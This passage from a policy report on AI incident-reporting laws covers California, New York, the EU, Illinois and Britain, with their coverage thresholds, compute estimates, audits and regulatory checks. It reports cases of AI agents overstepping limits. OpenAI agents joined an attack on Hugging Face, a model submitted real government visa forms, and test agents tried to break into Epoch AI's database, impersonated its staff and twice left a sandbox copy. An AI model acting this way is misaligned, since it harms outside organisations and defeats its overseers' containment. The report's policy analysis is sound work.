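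President Trump has also tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order issued on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported Wiener's complaint that the administration was telling states not to act while doing nothing itself. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order was issued.

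Congress could set a national standard without overriding the states' laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let the state agency recognise a federal reporting rule that is about as strict as its own or stricter, and developers could follow the federal rule instead. Under the RAISE Act, developers would still have to send New York a copy of each federal report at the same time as they file it.

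## Deciding which firms must report

A statute that requires incident reports must also specify which firms have to file them, which lawmakers do with a test called a coverage threshold. A firm that falls outside the threshold doesn't have to report even a severe accident under the statute. Lawmakers can choose among five kinds of test and often combine them.

| Test | What it measures | Who can check it | How a firm falls outside it |
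|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic operations used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP) | The developer, and partly its cloud provider | It trains smaller models, or builds on a model that another firm trained |
| Revenue | A company's sales over a year | Auditors and tax authorities; anyone, if the company is listed | It has rich investors but few customers |
| Capability | What a model can do, usually judged by test scores | Anyone with access to the model | Its model scores below the best, or no outsider can test it |
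| Type of use | The purpose of a system, such as hiring or diagnosis | Customers and the regulators of that sector | The supplier declares a different purpose |
| Designation | An authority's judgement of one model or firm | The authority and the courts | The authority has not heard of it or has not acted |

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and any two honest estimates should roughly agree. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy", though the most suitable one for now. Training compute also doesn't reflect how a company uses a model after training. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but running 700 copies of a model adds nothing to its training compute.

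### The thresholds in California, New York and the EU

*California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) had combined revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

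Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about each new frontier model, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They may not punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from internal use of their models.

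SB 53's penalties for failing to report an incident also apply only to large frontier developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them for each violation. The attorney general might be able to sue smaller frontier developers that fail to report under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state sue businesses for breaking other statutes.

The RAISE Act uses the same two figures, according to the New York State Senate, and its penalties for failing to report also apply only to large developers. The act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. The office will publish a list of those that have filed. SB 53 does not create a register, and New York's leaves out smaller frontier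 developers, so neither state can readily tell which small firms must report incidents to it.

New York's legislature originally chose a test based on spending, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes as a threshold of $100 million in computing costs alongside the 10^26 operations. An amendment in March 2026 replaced it with California's revenue test. A start-up that spends $200 million on training before it has any customers would have met the old test for the heavier duties, but does not meet the new one. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

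In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents. A provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, whatever the company's revenue. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice the EU threshold.

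A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to make an estimate before the main training run. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and carry out its duties in the meantime. The Commission won't accept added safeguards as evidence that a model poses no systemic risk.

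The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. One criterion is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider. California and New York have no similar power, so a highly capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations stays outside their laws until their legislatures change the definition.

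Some people in Europe think 10^25 is no longer the right threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but doesn't appear to have changed the figure.

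A higher threshold would exempt firms whose models are no longer unusually capable, but also some whose models still are, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The EU could address both problems by raising the threshold for costly duties, such as extensive testing, and keeping it at 10^25 floating-point operations for incident reports.

### Working out a model's training compute

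The usual formula for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The computer performs roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, and defines P as the total number of parameters. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, P should be the number of active parameters, because the Commission's general method counts the operations the computer performs. Using the total would overstate the compute about twentyfold for a model with a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

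With 49 billion active parameters and an assumed 20 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × 49 billion × 20 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^24. The table shows how the result changes with the number of tokens.

| Training tokens | Training compute | EU line (10^25) | California and New York line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 34 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the line | Below |
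| 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 340 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | Above | At the line |

If the developer releases the model's parameters but not its token count, outsiders can find P from the files but have no reliable way to find D. They therefore can't tell whether the company must file incident reports in Europe. The AI Act requires a public summary of the training data, but the Commission's template requires the amount of text only in broad bands. The highest band starts at 10 trillion tokens, so it includes both 20 and 40 trillion.

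The exemption for open-source models makes this harder to check. A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, including a record of the training compute, unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that believes its model is below the compute threshold can therefore skip the document that would show whether it is right. The Commission can still ask for the figure, but it first has to suspect a problem.

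Even an honest developer has some latitude, because the Commission accepts an estimate if the developer's best judgement is that it falls within 30% of the true figure. A company that used 44 trillion tokens could in good faith report slightly less than 10^25.

The total also depends on what counts as training. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even data that the developer throws away. Suppose 5 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens came from another model of the same size, and the developer kept one generated token in ten. The other model would have generated 50 trillion tokens. At two operations per active parameter per token, that would add 4.9 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to about 1.1 × 10^25, putting the same model above the threshold.

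The Commission leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A company could therefore spend heavily on a large internal model and release a distilled version that falls below the threshold.

Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. In the Commission's example, Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 23 days, and 10^26 operations take ten times as long. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training runs at the two thresholds cost about $11 million and $112 million, excluding staff,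 data and failed runs. An authority could cross-check a developer's figure this way, because a cloud provider's bills show chip-hours even if the developer keeps its token count secret.

### Six firms under the three laws

The next table applies the laws to six kinds of firm. It shows only duties to report AI incidents, assuming the incident meets the statutory definition.

| Firm | California and New York | EU |
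|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Must report, for models above 10^26 | Must report, for models above 10^25 on the EU market |
| Well-funded start-up with little revenue | Must report above 10^26, but faces no set penalty for failing to | The same as a leading laboratory |
| Company fine-tuning an open-weight model | No duty | Normally no duty |
| Foreign developer of the 49-billion open-weight model | No duty below 340 trillion tokens | Depends on the token count |
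| Testing contractor | No duty | No duty |
| Hospital using a model | No duty | None yet; from December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk uses |

SB 53 requires even leading laboratories to report only incidents involving their frontier models. For their other general-purpose models, they are "encouraged, but not required" to report. Suppose hundreds of agents broke into another company while running on an OpenAI or Google research model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, too few for it to count as a frontier model. The developer would not have to report the break-in to California, however much damage the agents did.

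A revenue test can miss a well-funded start-up. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product on sale. At the prices above, that would pay for more than 25 training runs of 10^26 operations. A company like this that trained such a model would have to report incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework. A start-up that sells nothing may also fall outside the EU law, because it has not put a model on the market.

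A company that adapts an open-weight model does too little training to count as the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's threshold, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Fine-tuning the 49-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would use about one two-thousandth of its original training compute. The company would need to train on nearly 7 trillion tokens to reach a third.

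The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this rule as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive paperwork. Even a company above the one-third threshold normally has to document only its own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on the full duties. The rule is an interpretation that the EU's Court of Justice could reject. Under SB 53, the fine-tuner is not covered for a different reason. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used the required computing power or intends to, so another firm's training run shouldn't count.

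The amount of computing used to fine-tune a model is a poor measure of how much the model's risk changes. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that they could undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A rule that covered everyone who can do this would bind thousands of hobbyists and small businesses. It would be more practical to require reports from companies that fine-tune a model and offer it to many users, since most of the harm would come through those companies.

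### Testing contractors and the Irregular incidents

Irregular is a security company that evaluates models for AI developers. In 2026, incidents occurred in tests it ran with models from Meta and Google. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require Irregular to report incidents, because neither law covers a firm that only tests models trained by others. EU law also places the duty to report on the model's provider.

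Meta and Google would have to report an incident that met the statutory definition and involved one of their frontier models. But California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer may know only what the contractor tells it about a test on the contractor's computers. If the contractor takes three weeks to investigate before telling the developer, the state may wait five weeks for a report that still meets the deadline.

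SB 53 also does not treat lending a model to an evaluator as deployment. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer would have to publish a transparency report before outsiders could test the model. But it also means an unreleased model can run on another company's computers without public notice.

A contractor that works for several developers may notice a pattern of incidents that none of them can see alone. If one faulty test environment let models from two developers reach the internet, each developer would know about its own model and might regard the event as a one-off, but the contractor would know that it had happened twice. The contractor could report this through California's public channel, though a confidentiality agreement might discourage it. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover a frontier developer's own safety employees, so the contractor's staff would probably have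 to rely on more general laws.

Legislators could require a contractor to tell the developer about an incident within 24 hours and send a short notice to the authority. The developer would then supply the technical explanation. Contract terms that forbid such a notice should be unenforceable. The main risk is that developers would hire fewer outside testers to avoid the extra scrutiny. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the same report whether a developer runs a test itself or pays someone else to run it.

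### Cloud providers and deployers

Cloud companies rent out many of the chips used to train models, so they can help an authority find developers that have not come forward. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

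A cloud provider can count the chip-hours it sells, but it may not know whether a customer used them to train one large model, train 20 small ones or answer users' questions. A developer could also split its training between two providers. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have their own data centres, so reports from cloud providers would reveal little about their training. The reports would be most useful for finding start-ups and foreign developers, and they need not include customers' data or code. An annual list of customers that used more than 5 million H100 hours, or the equivalent on other chips, would give a regulator a small number of firms to ask about their training compute.

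Deployers, the organisations that use a model in their work but did not train it, see harm that the developer may never hear about. If an AI system drops a drug allergy from a patient's notes, the hospital will probably find out first. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. Article 26 requires deployers to report these incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities.

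Europe has postponed most of this. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, delayed the main high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The delay covers Article 26 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 73 is in another chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have little or no effect before those dates. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms that the law did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

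Even after those dates, many hospital systems will fall outside the rules. A system already on the market comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have separate rules. The supplier also has some control over whether its product counts as a safety component, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bases this on the purpose the supplier sets. It excludes systems meant solely for convenience or efficiency. The Act's high-risk list includes tools that sort emergency patients by urgency but probably not general chatbots that doctors use to summarise notes, even though a bad summary could also harm a patient.

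American law on medical devices offers a simpler model. If a device may have caused a death or serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report a death to the Food and Drug Administration by the same deadline. The hospital does not need to understand how the device failed. A similar rule for AI could require only a report of what happened, which product was involved and who supplied it. The supplier would then have to pass the report on to the model's developer, because the hospital may not know whose model the product uses.

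### Developers outside the country

Committees have little power over people abroad, but a statute can set conditions for selling in the country. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Providers outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative in the Union, which keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk. Whether the foreign developer of the 49-billion model needs a representative therefore also depends on the undisclosed token count.

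A foreign developer can also avoid the provider's obligations by clearly excluding the EU from the places where people may use or distribute its model. A company that then builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider instead. That company would have to comply even if it is much smaller and knows little about how the developer trained the model, so European businesses should check a model's licence before they build on it.

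Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent requests for information about safety and security at the end of that month. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission hasn't named them, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law. The replies suggest that foreign developers will answer a regulator that can bar them from a large market.

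That threat is weaker for open-weight models, because the Commission cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative, though New York asks large developers for three contacts. Congress could require foreign developers to appoint a representative before they sell access to a model in the United States. It could also require companies that host foreign open-weight models commercially to report incidents they learn of.

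### Voluntary reports

Some useful reports will come from people whom no sensible law would require to report, such as a student who finds that a small model can break into a website. They can use the public reporting channels in California and New York. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. Legislators and the public don't automatically see that information.

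People report more readily when they have something to gain. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to NASA's aviation reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. An AI law could offer small developers and contractors similar protection if they report promptly and preserve their records. Large developers that already have a duty to report should not get this protection, since they could use it to escape penalties for serious failures.

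### The case against burdening small firms

Legal costs are a heavier burden for a start-up than for a large company. Even an exempt start-up has to read the law and estimate its compute to find out that it is exempt. If the law's definitions are vague, a firm without a legal department may also have to hire a lawyer to find out whether it must report an event. If lawmakers set the threshold too low, some developers may decide not to release open-weight models, which researchers and small businesses use because they can run and modify them cheaply.

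In SB 53, California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but added that those companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. The EU's lawmakers concluded in the Omnibus that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected, partly because technical standards were late.

The available cost estimates mostly concern duties other than incident reporting. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that bringing an average high-risk system worth €170,000 into compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality-management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. Both estimates came before the final Act, and neither gives the cost of an incident report.

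A short report should be much cheaper. If two people each spent two working days on it at $150 an hour, it would cost $4,800. Monitoring costs more, because a company has to keep logs of what its models do and have someone look at them. But a developer that has trained a model with 10^26 operations has probably spent around $100 million on computing alone, so it should be able to afford to keep logs. The objection is stronger against the EU's threshold, which a company can reach for about $11 million, and strongest against duties on fine-tuners and deployers, most of which have never trained a large model.

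A company's size is also a poor guide to how much harm its model could do. A break-in by an AI agent harms the victim just as much if the agent's developer had only $10 million in revenue. Lawmakers can give small firms lighter duties without exempting them completely. The Omnibus does this for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it extended simpler documentation and lower fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

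An incident-reporting law could set duties in tiers, according to what each firm can see and afford:

| Firm | Suggested duty |
|---|---|
| Large or well-funded frontier developer | Full incident reports, a safety framework and regular risk summaries |
| Smaller frontier developer | Registration and incident reports on a short form, with a modest penalty for hiding one |
| Testing contractor | Notice to the developer within 24 hours, and a short notice to the authority |
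| Cloud provider | An annual list of its largest computing customers |
| Hospital or similar deployer | A report of serious harm to its supplier and its usual regulator |
| Everyone else | A voluntary channel with protection for prompt reports |

California should start with the second row. The state already requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents. Registration and a penalty would make that duty enforceable without extending it to more firms.

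### Covering companies by their overall activity

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes basing coverage mainly on the company instead of on each model. The test might be whether a company's annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold such as $1 billion. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi, which such a test would cover.

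They argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, including its security, internal use of AI and unfinished research. Models are also hard to define when developers constantly retrain, combine and distil them. A company can design a model to stay just below a compute threshold, but it cannot easily hide a billion dollars of spending from its auditors. A spending test would leave out universities and most small firms but would cover a well-funded start-up before it had any customers.

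A spending test has its own gaps. An efficient developer might build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion, and a company could move its research to a partner or label some of it as ordinary product work. Foreign companies may not publish comparable accounts. Testing contractors and hospitals would still need separate rules. The test would therefore work better alongside the compute threshold than in place of it.

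California could combine the two fairly easily. Its law already gives large companies extra duties, so legislators could require those companies to report incidents involving any general-purpose model of any size that they have trained. They could also count a frontier developer as large if either its revenue or its yearly spending on AI development exceeded $500 million.

California has an early chance to consider this, because the Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. Ziosi lists which companies to cover among the choices the state faces in carrying out the law. The statute requires the department to focus the definition of a large frontier developer on "well-resourced" developers. A start-up with $3 billion in the bank fits that description, though a revenue test could miss it. The department must also consider whether people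 outside the company can verify that a firm is covered. With a compute threshold, they can do so only if developers have to disclose how they calculated their figure.

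## Checking what firms disclose

A developer can miscalculate or misstate its own training compute, or anything else it reports, by accident or on purpose. It can also describe one incident accurately and leave out another. To detect either problem, a legislature needs a second source that does not depend on the company, such as an auditor, a government tester, an employee, or an organisation whose systems the developer's model entered.

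### What a second source adds

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department during testing. Hoefer (2026) explained in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted that, in May and again in August. Anthropic told the government about it. The department processed none of the applications and said that the episode had not compromised its systems. A full account of the incident needed information from both parties, because only Anthropic could explain why the forms had been sent and only the department could say what had happened to them.

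A second pair of reports, published in November, came from two small organisations: Trajectory Labs, which evaluates models, and the research group Epoch AI. Trajectory had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on Epoch's live website, where they tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that Trajectory was candid because it knew Epoch would publish too. That is plausible, but Epoch publishes research for a living and had the skill to read its own server logs, whereas a hospital or a small shop might never notice agents doing the same on its site.

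Neither organisation was required to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* pointed out that even a compulsory report may go unchecked. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but European rules do not require an independent investigation.

California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for what they disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but Stanford Law School's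 *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also found no independent audit requirement and no dedicated regulator.

The table compares the main checks that legislatures have adopted or are considering.

| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | What reaches the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Records of whether it followed its own framework | A redacted public summary |
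| European Commission inquiry | The EU | The Commission | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | Nothing automatically |
| Testing by Britain's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government | Whatever the developer agrees to share | What the institute publishes or tells a committee |
| Embedded evaluators, proposed | For the law to settle | For the law to settle | Much of what an employee can see | For the law to settle |
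| Whistleblower | Often the employee, who risks a career | Nobody | What the job revealed | In California, a yearly anonymised summary |
| Affected organisation | The organisation | Nobody | Its own logs and losses | What it publishes or tells a committee |

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty applies to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines by the same compute and revenue tests as California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), so the first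 findings may not appear until late 2028 or after.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed a framework that the developer wrote, so the findings depend heavily on the framework's wording. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff reviewed the alert of 27 June 2026 and let the test continue. If the framework said that staff will "review alerts promptly", an auditor might find that they had complied. If it said that staff must stop any test in which agents reach the internet without permission, the auditor would have to report a breach.

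Legislators will see only part of the audit results. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, developers must publish summarised and redacted audit reports and share those versions with the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the two offices get the full reports. Illinois legislators should settle this point before 2028, because neither office can give them a full report it never received.

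OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0. A representative of the industry group TechNet complained that the audits would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits. Later amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the handling of proprietary information.

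TechNet has a point about judgement. An accounting firm can easily check whether OpenAI kept an incident log and responded to its alerts, but few accountants could say whether a test environment was secure enough for a new model. The lack of standards is a reason to begin with the first kind of question, but not a reason to reject auditing altogether.

A greater worry is that the developer picks the auditor, who will want to be hired again. Some of the best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired its own auditor to measure its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about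 half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the choice of auditor may account for only part of the improvement. Auditors of AI companies probably also have more room to please a client, because judgements about a company's controls, unlike chimney readings, often have no right answer. Illinois could keep most of its law as it is and have a state agency assign the auditor, with the developer still paying.

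California's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in 2026 and told state agencies to implement them quickly, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These laws should help a developer or an agency find a competent checker, but they do not seem to oblige a frontier developer to hire one.

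On 18 November, Governor Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. If the legislature agreed, auditors could measure a company against state standards, which would be firmer than the company's own promises. He also wants wider incident reporting and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. All of these measures need new legislation.

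In the meantime California must decide how to apply its existing law. SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out before the law passed. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. In their Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues expect the state's early choices, including the level of detail in safety frameworks, to shape how it manages AI risk for years. They are sympathetic to the law, but write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, which public bodies need in order to check companies' evidence.

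### The European Commission's powers

Someone outside the company has to test a model to establish what it can do, because an audit of procedures cannot show this. The European Commission has some of the strongest legal powers to require such testing. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. It must state the purpose of the request, a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model through an ordinary software interface or further technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

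The Commission sent its first requests to companies in August 2026. The threat of a fine gave those that answered a good reason not to lie, but their replies are still self-reported. How well the Commission can check them depends largely on how often it goes on to test a model.

Because the replies are confidential, members of the European Parliament are unlikely to see them. They could still ask the Commission for figures that would not reveal trade secrets: how many companies answered late, how many answers the Commission considered incomplete, and how many answers it has checked with its own evaluation.

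### Evaluators inside the company

Some proposals would place evaluators inside the developers permanently. Australia's Joint Select Committee on AI recommended this in its final report, and wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. Since the big developers train their models outside Australia, the committee suggested they could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The recommendations have no legal force. But according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the government had already announced on 10 November that it would require independent evaluation and prompt incident reports, enforced by a new regulator.

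Evaluators with regular access would avoid some of the limits on the METR and Redwood researchers, who had six days at OpenAI and an agreed list of questions. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May could have seen the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also asked Congress to require risk assessments and to let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks.

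Bank supervision suggests that evaluators embedded with an AI developer for years may come to see problems as its staff do. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what its supervisors had missed, and his 2009 report described a culture of deference to the banks. Moving evaluators to another developer every year or two would help, as would paying them from a levy instead of a contract.

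The power to halt development is more contentious. President Trump wants to win the technology race with China and has dismissed the need for guardrails. An administration could also misuse the power, for example by stopping a company that had criticised it. TechNet's complaint about subjective judgements is stronger here than it was against the Illinois audits, because there is no agreed test for when a model is too powerful to contain. A statute could reduce the danger by requiring written reasons, a short time limit and quick court review.

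Others think Amodei asks for too little. The Associated Press reported that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, and that a campaign group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. Amodei's company, which had listed its shares two weeks earlier, would be subject to the rules he is asking for, so it has reasons to prefer rules that a rich developer can meet.

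Congress can adopt parts of the package separately. Evaluators who report to a public body would be useful even if nobody could order a halt, and their findings would help lawmakers judge whether that power is needed.

### Britain's "Guardrails for growth" report

Britain's checks on AI developers depend on access that the companies can withdraw. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this one of its main criticisms in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November after it questioned four developers in October. The committee praised the AI Security Institute's research but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

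The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. Ministers have not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. The state has no legal right of access to models.
3. No independent body has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and use inside the company are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
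6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. Nobody has the power to restrict or stop a dangerous deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
9. People harmed by AI lack clear routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

Five of these gaps (the second, third, fifth, sixth and tenth) are mainly about information. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger another assessment. The committee also recommends compulsory incident reporting and protected channels for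 whistleblowers. It goes further than California or New York by counting the lack of any duty to report near misses as part of the sixth gap.

Separating the regulator from the institute makes sense. The institute's researchers need developers to talk to them frankly, and developers might be less frank with people who could stop a release. But a new regulator would need its own technical staff or would rely heavily on the institute's advice.

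The government normally answers a select committee report within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, partly indicated its view on 30 November, when he spoke to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he wanted countries to agree that developers should be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI.

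These aims match several of the committee's recommendations, but Burnham's immediate request was still voluntary. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The committee had called much the same arrangement insufficient. Committee members could ask in January whether the government will legislate if a company declines the offer.

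### Protection for employees

An employee may know about a problem that no auditor thought to look for. OpenAI reportedly dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, although its witness told New York's council that the company had strong policies against retaliation. Whether the law protected the researchers depends on their jobs, what they shared, and with whom.

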